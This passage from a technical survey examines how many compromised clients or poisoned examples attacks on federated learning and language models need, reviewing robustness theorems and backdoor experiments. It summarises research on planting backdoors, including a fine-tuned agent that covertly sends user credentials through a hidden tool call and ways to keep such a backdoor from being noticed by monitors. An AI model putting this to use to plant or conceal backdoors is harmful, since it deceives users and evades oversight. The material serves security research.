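This is a judgement about motives and security. The paper does not estimate how often anyone breaks into such institutions or how long intruders stay. It takes data poisoning by an institution's customers more seriously, and tests cases in which the hostile customers all use one institution or are spread across many.

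### Where the percentages come from

Shejwalkar and colleagues say they took their practical ranges from two surveys and from discussions among experts, for which they cite a document from a 2020 Google workshop. They did not measure the 0.1% and 0.01% themselves. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them unusual knowledge of a real system but also an interest in its reputation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, one of the two surveys, lists as an open question what fraction of clients it is reasonable to assume an attacker might compromise.

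Later researchers have not settled on these figures. In 2026, Chen and colleagues called large hostile populations "economically implausible" and recommended testing with 1% to 10% of clients, 10 to 1,000 times the earlier ceilings. They give no prices to support the new range, and their experiments use 100 clients, so 1%, or one client, is the smallest share they could test.

Other papers still test much higher rates. *XFED* (2026), which presents a new attack, tests 1% to 30% of clients, including in a simulated system of 10,000 devices. *FIDELIS* (2025), which presents a defence, tests 5% to 45% of clients in systems of 50 to 150. An attacker could conceivably reach these rates in systems of that size. At $25 a phone, 30% of 10,000 clients would cost $75,000. But it would be a mistake to apply the results to a system of a billion phones.

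Evidence from real attackers could settle the matter, but there is very little of it. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there had been no widely reported poisoning backdoor attacks on wireless federated learning, which runs over mobile and wi-fi networks. They do mention attackers who poisoned Google's spam filter by sending it malicious emails, but that filter is not a federated system. A book chapter by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, covers healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles. Its abstract says that the examples include "documented incidents, academic research, or industry" reports, so some may be laboratory simulations.

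None of these works identifies a known poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. The limits on attackers' budgets are therefore inferred from prices, security measures and likely motives, rather than from the behaviour of real attackers. The lack of known cases could mean that such attacks are too expensive to be worthwhile, or that a few succeeded and went unnoticed.

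## How few clients are enough?

One client is enough if the server takes a plain average and accepts updates of any size, however many honest clients take part. Suppose 49 honest clients all send +1 for some parameter, and a 50th, hostile client wants the mean to be −1. If all clients have equal weight, it needs to send −99. With 5,000 clients in total, it would need to send −9,999.

Norm bounding removes this advantage. With a limit of 1, the most harmful update the hostile client can send is −1, which lowers the mean only from 1 to 0.96. The attacker now needs 25 of the 50 clients to bring the mean down to zero and 26 to make it negative. With the limit in place, adding honest clients does make the attack harder. Among 5,000 clients, one hostile client lowers the mean by only 0.0004.

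This calculation assumes that the honest clients' updates all point in the same direction. If they don't, they partly cancel out. Suppose each honest update still has size 1, but their average has size only 0.1. Five hostile clients that all push against that average now outweigh the other 45, because 5 is more than 45 × 0.1 = 4.5. The minimum has dropped from 26 clients to five, even though the size limit is the same.

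### What the robust rules tolerate

Researchers have proved how many hostile clients the main robust rules can tolerate. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) lists the conditions, which give the following limits for 50 clients, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of hostile ones. Bulyan is a rule that combines Krum with a kind of trimmed mean.

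| Rule | Condition | Most hostile clients among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no size limit | $f = 0$ | 0 |
| Bulyan | $f \le (n-3)/4$ | 11 |
| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$ | 23 |
| Trimmed mean | $f < n/2$, and the server trims at least $f$ values from each end | 24 |
| Median | $f < n/2$ | 24 |

Norm bounding is missing because it had no established theoretical threshold when Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules in 2022.

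It would be easy to conclude from the table that an attacker needs nearly half the clients to do any harm under Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. The theorems guarantee much less than that. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues proved that the chosen update points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true direction of improvement. For the median and the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues proved that the trained model ends up within a certain distance of the best possible one. For the trimmed mean, that distance is roughly proportional to

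$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{dn}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the hostile share of clients and $d$ is the number of examples each client holds. With 50 clients and 100 examples each, the second term is about 0.014. The first is 0.01 if 10% of clients are hostile and 0.04 if 40% are. Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term but not the first, unless it also lowers the hostile share. The possible harm therefore starts with the first hostile client and grows with each one after that. Yin and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of problems, no other rule could do fundamentally better.

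Such bounds leave out constant factors, so errors of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $100/\sqrt{d}$ count as the same. Fang and colleagues point out that such a factor makes a large difference in practice. By controlling fewer than half the clients, they raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 11% to 75%.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which the median goes wrong even though fewer than half of the clients are hostile. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile clients send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. The parameter therefore moves in the wrong direction, even though an honest client sent −0.1 and the two extreme values had no direct effect on the result.

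The theorems also have conditions that real systems rarely meet. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates all come from the same distribution and contain little noise. With 50 clients, one of them hostile, their formula requires the true gradient to be about 10 times as large as the typical error in one honest client's estimate of it. With 23 hostile clients, that factor rises to about 120. The proof for the median requires far more clients than the model has parameters. With 50 clients, its condition fails for any model with more than about a dozen parameters, even if no client is hostile.

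A rule can still work well where the theorem does not apply. Yin and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits among 40 machines and gave two of them wrong labels. The wrong labels lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier with several thousand parameters from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

### One client among ten

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, ran one of the first experiments with a single hostile client. They divided the 60,000 training pictures in Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale images of clothes and shoes, among ten clients who all took part in every round. The attacker wanted the shared model to label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker without affecting its other answers. Because each client's update had a weight of one tenth,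 the hostile client multiplied its malicious change by ten to compensate.

Under plain averaging, the model's confidence in the wrong label was 63% in the second round, 93% in the third and 99% in the fourth. The model still became accurate on ordinary pictures. When the attacker also used the previous round to predict the honest updates, confidence reached 82% in the second round. Under plain averaging, the attack required enlarging the update. It failed completely when the hostile client instead trained on 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal and did not enlarge its update.

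The single client also succeeded against two robust rules. Krum chose the hostile update in 26 of 40 rounds. With the median, the model's confidence in the wrong label was close to 90% in 11 of 14 rounds, and the client did not need to enlarge its update. Both rules are supposed to tolerate one hostile client in ten, since the limit is three for Krum and four for the median. The attack's success is consistent with the theorems behind the rules, because they concern whether the model as a whole learns, and a model that misclassifies one sandal can still be a good model. Bhagoji and colleagues add that the theorems' conditions generally don't hold for neural networks.

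Some assumptions made the attack harder, since the attacker could not see the other clients' updates and the clients all held similar data, which should make a hostile update stand out. Other assumptions made it much easier. The attacker needed only one wrong answer and controlled one client in ten, a compromised client rate of 10%. The researchers also studied 100 clients, with the server selecting ten per round, but one client is still 1% of that total. These experiments are therefore good evidence about attacks on small groups, such as a consortium of ten hospitals, but weak evidence about an attack from one phone among ten million.

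In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) report backdoor success rates of 70% to 100% in most of their tests with a single hostile client.

### One client in 10,000

Several papers had argued that a model trained with plain averaging cannot converge if even one client is hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this for untargeted attacks at the much lower rates that they consider affordable for an attacker. Besides FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 they used Purchase, a collection of shopping records. These are the accuracies they give for plain averaging:

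| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The models did learn, which contradicts the strong form of the earlier claim. But ten points is a sizable loss from so few clients. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server received 50 updates in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 25,000. At a rate of 0.01%, only two or three of those updates would be hostile on average.

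In a system of 1,000 clients, 0.01% is a tenth of a client, and the paper does not explain how the researchers simulated that. The FEMNIST figures above come from the paper's introduction and contradict its main results, which put the loss from model poisoning at about two points and the loss from data poisoning at about five.

The way they measured accuracy matters more, because they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They also report that, under plain averaging, a single selected client doing model poisoning stops the model from learning any further. If that happened in round 400 of 500, the recorded accuracy would still be the best from the first 399 rounds. This measure is reasonable for an operator who saves a copy of the model after every round and can go back to it, but the damage could be far greater than the table shows for one who uses the final model.

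The results for robust aggregation rules are more reassuring. When 1% of clients were hostile (340 in the FEMNIST experiment), Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding each lost less than one point of accuracy in most settings. The researchers also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile, to see whether slow poisoning would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than five points.

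Norm bounding, the simple rule, did about as well as the complicated ones. With 10% of clients hostile, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm bounding did, even though 10% is well within the trimmed mean's theoretical limit. Theoretical limits are therefore a poor guide, because a rule can lose accuracy even when the share of hostile clients is below its limit, and norm bounding can protect accuracy without having an established limit.

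### When honest clients disagree

Robust rules reduce the influence of updates that differ from the rest, which works less well when honest updates differ too. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and three of them treat mostly children. Those three will send unusual updates, and the server cannot tell them from updates sent by attackers imitating such hospitals. If the server discards the updates, the model may work badly for children, but if it keeps them, three attackers could get the same updates accepted.

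Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe the disagreement between honest clients with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient that honest client $i$ computes from its own data and $\bar{g}$ the average of the honest gradients. The condition is that, for every possible setting of the model's parameters,

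$$\text{average of } \lVert g_i - \bar{g} \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2 \lVert \bar{g} \rVert^2$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains even when the model is as good as it can be for the honest clients together. $B$ covers any further disagreement that grows with the size of the average gradient. If $B$ is the only thing known about how fast disagreement grows, no training method can guarantee a bounded error unless

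$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

If $B = 0$, the limit is the familiar one half. If $B = 1$, it is one third, or at most 16 of 50 clients. If $B^2 = 2$, it is one quarter, or at most 12.

The proof is a mathematical version of the hospital problem. It constructs two groups of clients, either of which could be the hostile one, and shows that any model the server chooses is bad for the honest clients in at least one of the two cases.

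Attackers can also do harm below the limit. Allouah and colleagues proved that the guaranteed error can't be smaller than a multiple of

$$\frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2) f}\, G^2$$

With 50 clients and $B^2 = 2$, the fraction is about 0.02 for one hostile client, 1 for ten and 6 for twelve. The last two hostile clients that the limit allows therefore add far more to the possible harm than the first ten.

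The researchers also tested an extreme case, in which each client held pictures of only one digit. They used ten honest clients and one to nine hostile ones, which reversed the sign of their updates. Four robust rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, failed once the hostile share passed one quarter. Four attackers were therefore enough to defeat ten honest clients, although under the older theory the rules should have tolerated nine.

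### A lower bound that depends on angles

Diverse data also helps an attacker when the server uses a plain average with a limit on update size, because the honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, designed a backdoor attack around this effect. ("Non-IID" means that clients' data comes from different distributions.) The hostile clients' updates add up because they all push the shared model towards the same backdoored model, which the attacker prepared in advance.

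They derive a formula for the share of clients that the attacker needs. Suppose the attacker controls $C$ of $N$ clients and no update can be larger than 1. Each hostile client multiplies its update by a random factor between $a$ and $b$ to make the hostile updates less alike, so the average hostile push is $(a+b)/2$. The formula assumes that the honest updates oppose this push, though not all head-on. If an honest update is at an angle $\beta$ to the direction exactly opposite the hostile one, it pushes back with a strength of $\cos\beta$. The attackers win the round if

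$$C \cdot \frac{a+b}{2} \;\ge\; (N - C) \times \text{average of } \cos\beta$$

The researchers then replace $\cos\beta$ with the approximation $1 - \beta^2/2$. If $s$ is the average of $\beta^2$, with angles in radians, the condition becomes

$$\frac{C}{N} \;\ge\; \frac{2 - s}{a + b + 2 - s}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the attacker needs 51% of clients if all the honest updates directly oppose the hostile ones ($s = 0$). The share falls to 34% at $s = 1$ and to 5% at $s = 1.9$. In a system of 50 clients, the number needed falls from 26 to 18 and then to 3.

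The general pattern is right, but the low figures are not reliable. The formula reaches zero at $s = 2$, which would mean that the attacker needed no clients at all, and just above that it gives a negative number. This comes from the approximation, which is accurate for small angles and poor for large ones. If every honest update is at the same angle, the exact cosine gives the following shares:

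| $s$ | Angle | Share needed, by the formula | Share needed, with the exact cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 57° | 34% | 36% |
| 1.9 | 79° | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 81° | 0% | 14% |

At $s = 1.9$, the attacker needs more than three times as many clients as the formula gives, and more still if the angles vary. The exact share falls to zero only at 90 degrees, where honest updates neither help nor hinder the attack, so any push moves the model in the attacker's direction.

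Lai and colleagues also use a weak definition of success, counting a round as successful if the shared model moves even slightly closer to the backdoored one. The backdoor need not work after that round, and honest training may undo the movement in later rounds when the server selects no hostile clients. However, the formula describes the attacker's worst case, in which honest updates oppose the attack. If they don't, fewer clients may be enough. The formula is best used to explain why disagreement among honest clients helps the attacker, not to calculate how many clients a real attack would need.

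### One client in 200

Lai and colleagues tested their attack with 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of clients hostile. They used FEMNIST, divided among 3,400 clients, and tweets labelled by sentiment, divided among 5,600. The server selected 1% of clients per round. In many tests, each client also adapted the shared model to its own data, so the backdoor could work on one client and fail on another.

With 0.5% of clients hostile, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest clients, even though the server used robust training methods. That was 28 clients for the Twitter data and 17 for FEMNIST. The paper gives seven for FEMNIST, apparently a misprint. Among the most affected quarter of honest clients, the average success rate was 86%. With 1% of clients hostile, the attack affected every honest client to some degree.

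The 86% figure is inflated because the researchers chose that quarter of clients after the attack, partly by how well the attack had worked on them. They ranked the honest clients by the sum of the attack's success and the model's ordinary accuracy, then reported the success rate among those at the top. In one FEMNIST experiment, the rate was 98% for the top 1% of clients, 67% for the next 24%, 58% for the next 25% and 32% for the remaining half. The average over all honest clients was about 47%.

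Another problem with the success rate, as the paper defines it, is that it includes test examples whose correct label was already the one the attacker wanted triggered inputs to receive. If a client holds mostly such examples, its model could give that label to nearly everything and be right nearly every time, so the client would rank near the top even without an attack. Such clients are more common when data is very unevenly divided, as it was in many of these tests. The paper's explanation is that some clients are more affected because their data resembles the attacker's. Both explanations could be partly true.

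The experiments also only modestly support the idea that diversity in clients' data helps the attacker. With 1% of clients hostile, the average success rate was 83.3% when clients held very different data, 80.0% at a middle setting and 79.9% when their data was almost alike, so diversity can't explain much of the attack's success. One of the three training methods showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

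At 0.1%, the results depended heavily on the defence. In some FEMNIST tests, norm bounding or added noise cut the success rate to about 5% even among the most affected quarter of clients, but ordinary accuracy fell by 24 points.

### How one client can be enough and 1% too few

There is good evidence both that one client is enough and that 1% of clients can do almost nothing, because the two claims concern different situations. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments with ten clients, the hostile client supplied a tenth of the updates in every round, and plain averaging put no limit on the size of its update. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested 1%, hostile clients supplied about one update in a hundred, and the server used a rule that limited the effect of each update.

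The attackers also had different goals, which may matter as much as their numbers. An attacker who tries to lower a model's accuracy in general is working against every honest client, since all of them hold examples that counteract the attack. Few honest clients hold examples relevant to mislabelling one sandal or recognising a rare trigger, so an attacker with one of those goals meets much less resistance. The honest updates are then probably close to 90 degrees from the attack, and at that angle a small malicious update is enough.

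Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that backdoors are easier in this respect. They note that simply mislabelling examples can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, but has no effect on general accuracy even without any defence.

The difference between untargeted and backdoor attacks is clearest under norm bounding. With 1% of clients hostile, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. With the same share of hostile clients, Lai and colleagues found backdoor success rates as high as 91.6%. An operator who uses norm bounding therefore has good reason to think that a few hostile clients cannot ruin the model, though they may still be able to plant a backdoor in it.

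## How little poisoned data is enough?

As with compromised clients, the minimum for poisoned data could be a fixed number or a fixed share, and researchers disagree about which. Theoretical results are mostly shares, while recent experiments on language models mostly find fixed numbers. These results are compatible because they concern different attacks. The theory is mainly about inputs for which a model learns the right answer from clean data, and the experiments are about triggers that seldom or never appear in clean data.

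### The classic limit

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives labelled examples one at a time. Each example is genuine with probability $1-q$. Otherwise an attacker, who knows the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far, supplies any example they like. The learner has to get its error rate below $\epsilon$ however the genuine examples are distributed. Kearns and Li proved that for almost any interesting set of possible rules, no learner can do this unless

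$$q < \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

For 90% accuracy, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the malicious share must stay below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

An email filter shows why. Suppose 90% of a user's wanted mail comes from colleagues and 10% from a shop, while mail from a club is spam. The attacker adds club messages labelled "wanted", so that of every 11 messages with that label, nine come from colleagues, one from the shop and one from the club. Suppose instead that the club's mail is wanted and the shop's is spam, and the attacker adds shop messages. The messages labelled "wanted" then have the same mixture as before. If the attacker does the same with the spam examples, the training data is the same in both situations, and any rule the filter learns from it gets a tenth of the wanted mail wrong in one of them.

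Collecting more data doesn't help, because the mixture stays the same. Even just below the limit, learning takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the malicious share of the data is $\Delta$ below the limit, a learner needs at least on the order of $\epsilon/\Delta^2$ examples. For 90% accuracy ($\epsilon = 0.1$), that is roughly 1,000 examples at one percentage point below the limit and 100,000 at a tenth of a point.

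The errors are this harmful because the attacker chooses them. Many learning algorithms can be adapted to cope with random mislabelling of almost half the examples (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2025).

Above this limit, no learner can guarantee success, but a particular learner may fail well below it. Kearns and Li also proved that a learner can succeed by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, provided the malicious share is below $\epsilon/4$ and the learner has enough examples. For 90% accuracy, the share must be below 2.5% for this guarantee to hold. Finding the best rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

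The email example also shows that the limit depends on the attacker's goal. The attacker needed one false message for every genuine message from the shop. If only one in 100,000 messages were a genuine one from the shop, about one false message in 100,000 would create the same doubt. The attacker still needs a share of the data, but that share is smaller when the inputs they want to corrupt are rarer.

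### The minimum for a chosen model

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs to make the victim learn a particular model. The attacker can add examples but not remove any, and the victim picks the model with the lowest total loss, a measure of how badly a model fits its training data.

Write $\theta_p$ for the attacker's target model, $\theta$ for any other model, $L$ for total loss on the clean examples and $\ell$ for loss on a single example. The victim will choose the target only if the poisoned examples favour it by at least as much as the clean ones favour $\theta$. Leaving out a term for regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the number of poisoned examples $P$ must therefore satisfy

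$$P \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_p) - L(\theta)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\ell(\theta;x,y) - \ell(\theta_p;x,y)]}$$

The denominator is the most that a single poisoned example can favour the target.

Suppose the clean model has an average loss of 0.10 on 10,000 clean examples and the target model has an average loss of 0.16. Their total losses are 1,000 and 1,600, a gap of 600. If each poisoned example can reduce this gap by at most 3, the attacker needs at least 200 of them. With 100,000 clean examples and the same averages, the gap is 6,000 and the minimum is 2,000 poisoned examples, which is still 2% of the number of clean examples.

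But if the target behaves differently only on inputs absent from the clean data, the gap is zero however large the dataset is, so the bound does not imply that the minimum grows. A backdoor with a rare trigger comes close to this case.

The researchers compared the bound with the number of points their own attack used against a simple linear classifier:

| Attacker's aim | Clean examples | Points added | Lower bound |
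|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one low-income group as high-income | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| 5% error in telling the digit 1 from 7 | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 |
| 15% error on the same digits | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| 10% error in telling dogs from fish | 1,800 | 32 | 15 |
| 30% error on the same animals | 1,800 | 169 | 83 |

In the first row the attack was close to optimal, since no attack could have produced the same model with fewer than 1,667 points. In the other rows a better attack might need only half to four fifths as many points as were used. The share needed also varies a lot with the task. To reach 15% error on the digits, the attacker added almost half as many points as there were clean examples, but reaching 30% error on the animals took less than a tenth as many.

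These figures describe attacks on simple models with a single best solution. Neural networks don't have a single best solution, and their training may not reach the lowest loss, so the bound doesn't directly apply to them.

### The lethal dose

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, link the minimum amount of poison an attacker needs to how hard the task is to learn. Suppose the most efficient learner needs $m$ clean examples to get a particular input right. They conjecture that no defence can guarantee the right answer on that input if an attacker can poison about $T/m$ of the $T$ training examples, give or take a constant factor. They assume the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples.

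With 50,000 training examples and a task that takes 100 examples to learn, the lethal dose is on the order of 500 poisoned examples. If the task takes 1,000 examples to learn, the dose is about 50. The reasoning is that a random sample of $m$ examples, the number needed to learn the task, would then usually include a poisoned one, so the learner couldn't count on seeing enough clean examples.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several artificial tasks. In one, the learner has to memorise unrelated facts. Suppose there are 100 facts and each training example states one at random. The learner needs roughly 100 examples to have a good chance of seeing a given fact. In a set of 10,000 examples, each fact appears about 100 times, so an attacker can remove a fact from the training set by altering about 100 examples. They also proved it for a task in which the learner only has to label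 distinct clusters of inputs, and for one in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. It remains a conjecture for real data such as photographs.

For a given task, the dose is a fixed share of the training set, so doubling the data doubles the dose. But this is the dose that the best possible defence could withstand. Ordinary training has no such defence and may fail at a much lower dose, so an attack that succeeds with a fixed number of examples doesn't refute the conjecture.

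Wang and colleagues mention an earlier proof that an attacker whose goal already has a reasonable chance of happening by accident needs to replace only about $\sqrt{T}$ examples in a dataset of $T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is roughly 1,000 in a million, or 10,000 in 100 million, so the share needed falls as the dataset grows, even though the number of examples rises.

### 250 documents

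In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

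The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect the gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. It rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

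The experiment strongly suggests that the minimum does not grow in proportion to the data, but it does not show exactly what the minimum is. No values between 100 and 250 were tested, so the minimum could be 110 for one model and 240 for another. Data and model size also mostly grew together, and because larger models learn from fewer examples, their size may have offset the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range and only for the smaller models.

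In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the share.

The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many of them into the same training batch, an exception that could matter for federated learning. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so 50 poisoned examples in one step would do less than 50 spread across many.

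### Fewer than 100 in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose, such as answering questions safely. It uses much less data than pretraining, the first stage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The number rises by only three or four under the formula they fitted to the results, though they warn that other formulas might fit as well.

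They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made a much bigger difference. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. So even for one model and one backdoor, the minimum depends on the training settings.

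Attacks on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came at the start, later clean examples mostly removed the backdoor. When they all came at the end, the attack worked with 100 of them but not with 20.

### What later training removes

All these counts describe a model at or near the end of poisoning. Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor slowly weakened. Every version started with a success rate near 100%, but the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tested only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind makes the backdoor last longest.

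Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate almost to zero in Pythia. In the Llama experiments, a long run of clean fine-tuning also brought it almost to zero, however much poisoned data the model had been trained on.

The researchers therefore do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a finished product. Their 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, but an attacker may need more for the backdoor to survive until the public uses the model.

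*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) supports this caution. It tests how well backdoors that lead a model to take harmful actions survive several later stages of training. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage. Even the lower rate is three times the share of the training data that 250 documents made up for Souly and colleagues' largest model. At 0.1%, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts, where a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Each test used one random seed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

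### A backdoor that issues commands

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, measured how little poisoned data is enough to teach a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands called tool calls. Whenever the system date was in 2026, the backdoored agent did the requested work but also issued a tool call to send the user's credentials to the attacker. Its reply mentioned only the requested work.

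The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A run counted as successful if the agent issued the malicious command in at least 90% of triggered conversations. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations succeeded, even when they made up about 49% of the data. Success became common once there were about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

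The attack still did not succeed reliably. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their training losses were almost identical, so someone watching the training could not have told which runs had worked.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. The first half of this is well supported, but the second is less secure. They say that grouping the runs by share gives no steady trend:

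| Poisoned share | Successful runs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Over 65% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

There is a clear rise with one dip, which could be chance. The share and number of poisoned examples tend to rise together in this experiment because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The failures at 49% are better evidence because they show that a high share alone is not enough. To show that a low share does not prevent an attack from working, the researchers would need to use far more clean data, as Souly and colleagues did.

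### Too much poison

The attacker in this experiment also has to limit the number of poisoned examples, because too many can expose the backdoor. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors stayed hidden, meaning that the agent issued the malicious command in at most 2% of untriggered conversations. When they did, only 7 of 27 stayed hidden. With 795 clean examples, the typical backdoored agent issued the command in 94% of untriggered conversations, which anyone monitoring its commands would soon notice.

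This is probably because the agent has to learn both the command and the condition for issuing it. It learns the command from the poisoned examples, and it learns when to leave the command out from the clean examples, which have earlier dates and no malicious command. If most of the training data includes the command, always issuing it is a fairly good guess.

A larger clean dataset therefore helped this attacker, because it kept the backdoor hidden without preventing it. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments could not have revealed this effect, because they matched each poisoned harmful request with a harmful request that the model refused.

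### Why the numbers differ

The smallest successful counts range from about 15 to about 1,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes an attack that trains a model to begin its reply with "Sure" when a harmful request contains a trigger, without showing it a harmful answer. The attack needed about 50 poisoned examples to work on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of one to eight billion parameters.

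| Source | Backdoor behaviour | Training stage | Measure of success | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | Large rise in perplexity | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Answers in German | Fine-tuning | Over 80% of triggered inputs | 50 to 90 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Replies that begin with "Sure" | Fine-tuning | Nearly all triggered inputs | About 50 |
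| Pallakonda and colleagues | A hidden extra command | Fine-tuning | At least 90% of triggered inputs | At least 750, often over 1,000 |

The training stage can't explain the whole difference, since the lowest and highest figures in the table both come from fine-tuning. The task probably explains more. Producing gibberish or the word "Sure" is simple, whereas the agent had to produce an exact command alongside the correct one, and its trigger was a year that differed only slightly from the years in the clean examples. The units also differ, since a pretraining document here averaged 1,680 tokens, while a fine-tuning example may be a short question and answer. The learning rates differed too, and nobody has varied the task while holding everything else fixed.

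The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs can depend on how success is defined. In one setup in *The 'Sure' Trap*, after training on more than about 50 poisoned examples, the model began with "Sure" every time but almost always stopped without giving a harmful answer. That was enough data if success means replying "Sure", but not if it means giving a harmful answer.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies between models. One of them, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), studies adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train and share instead of a whole model. It found that the larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples produced a detectable effect, 19 made the backdoor work about half the time and 23 made it work over 90% of the time.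 In a model with seven billion parameters, 15 or fewer were enough to make it work reliably.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports no consistent pattern. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked almost every time in models with one and four billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The same model was among the most vulnerable to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing harmful requests. A third backdoor, which changed the sentiment of replies, worked at four sizes and failed at 7 and 70 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples that works for one model and behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how many would work for a different model or behaviour.

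### Can one example be enough?

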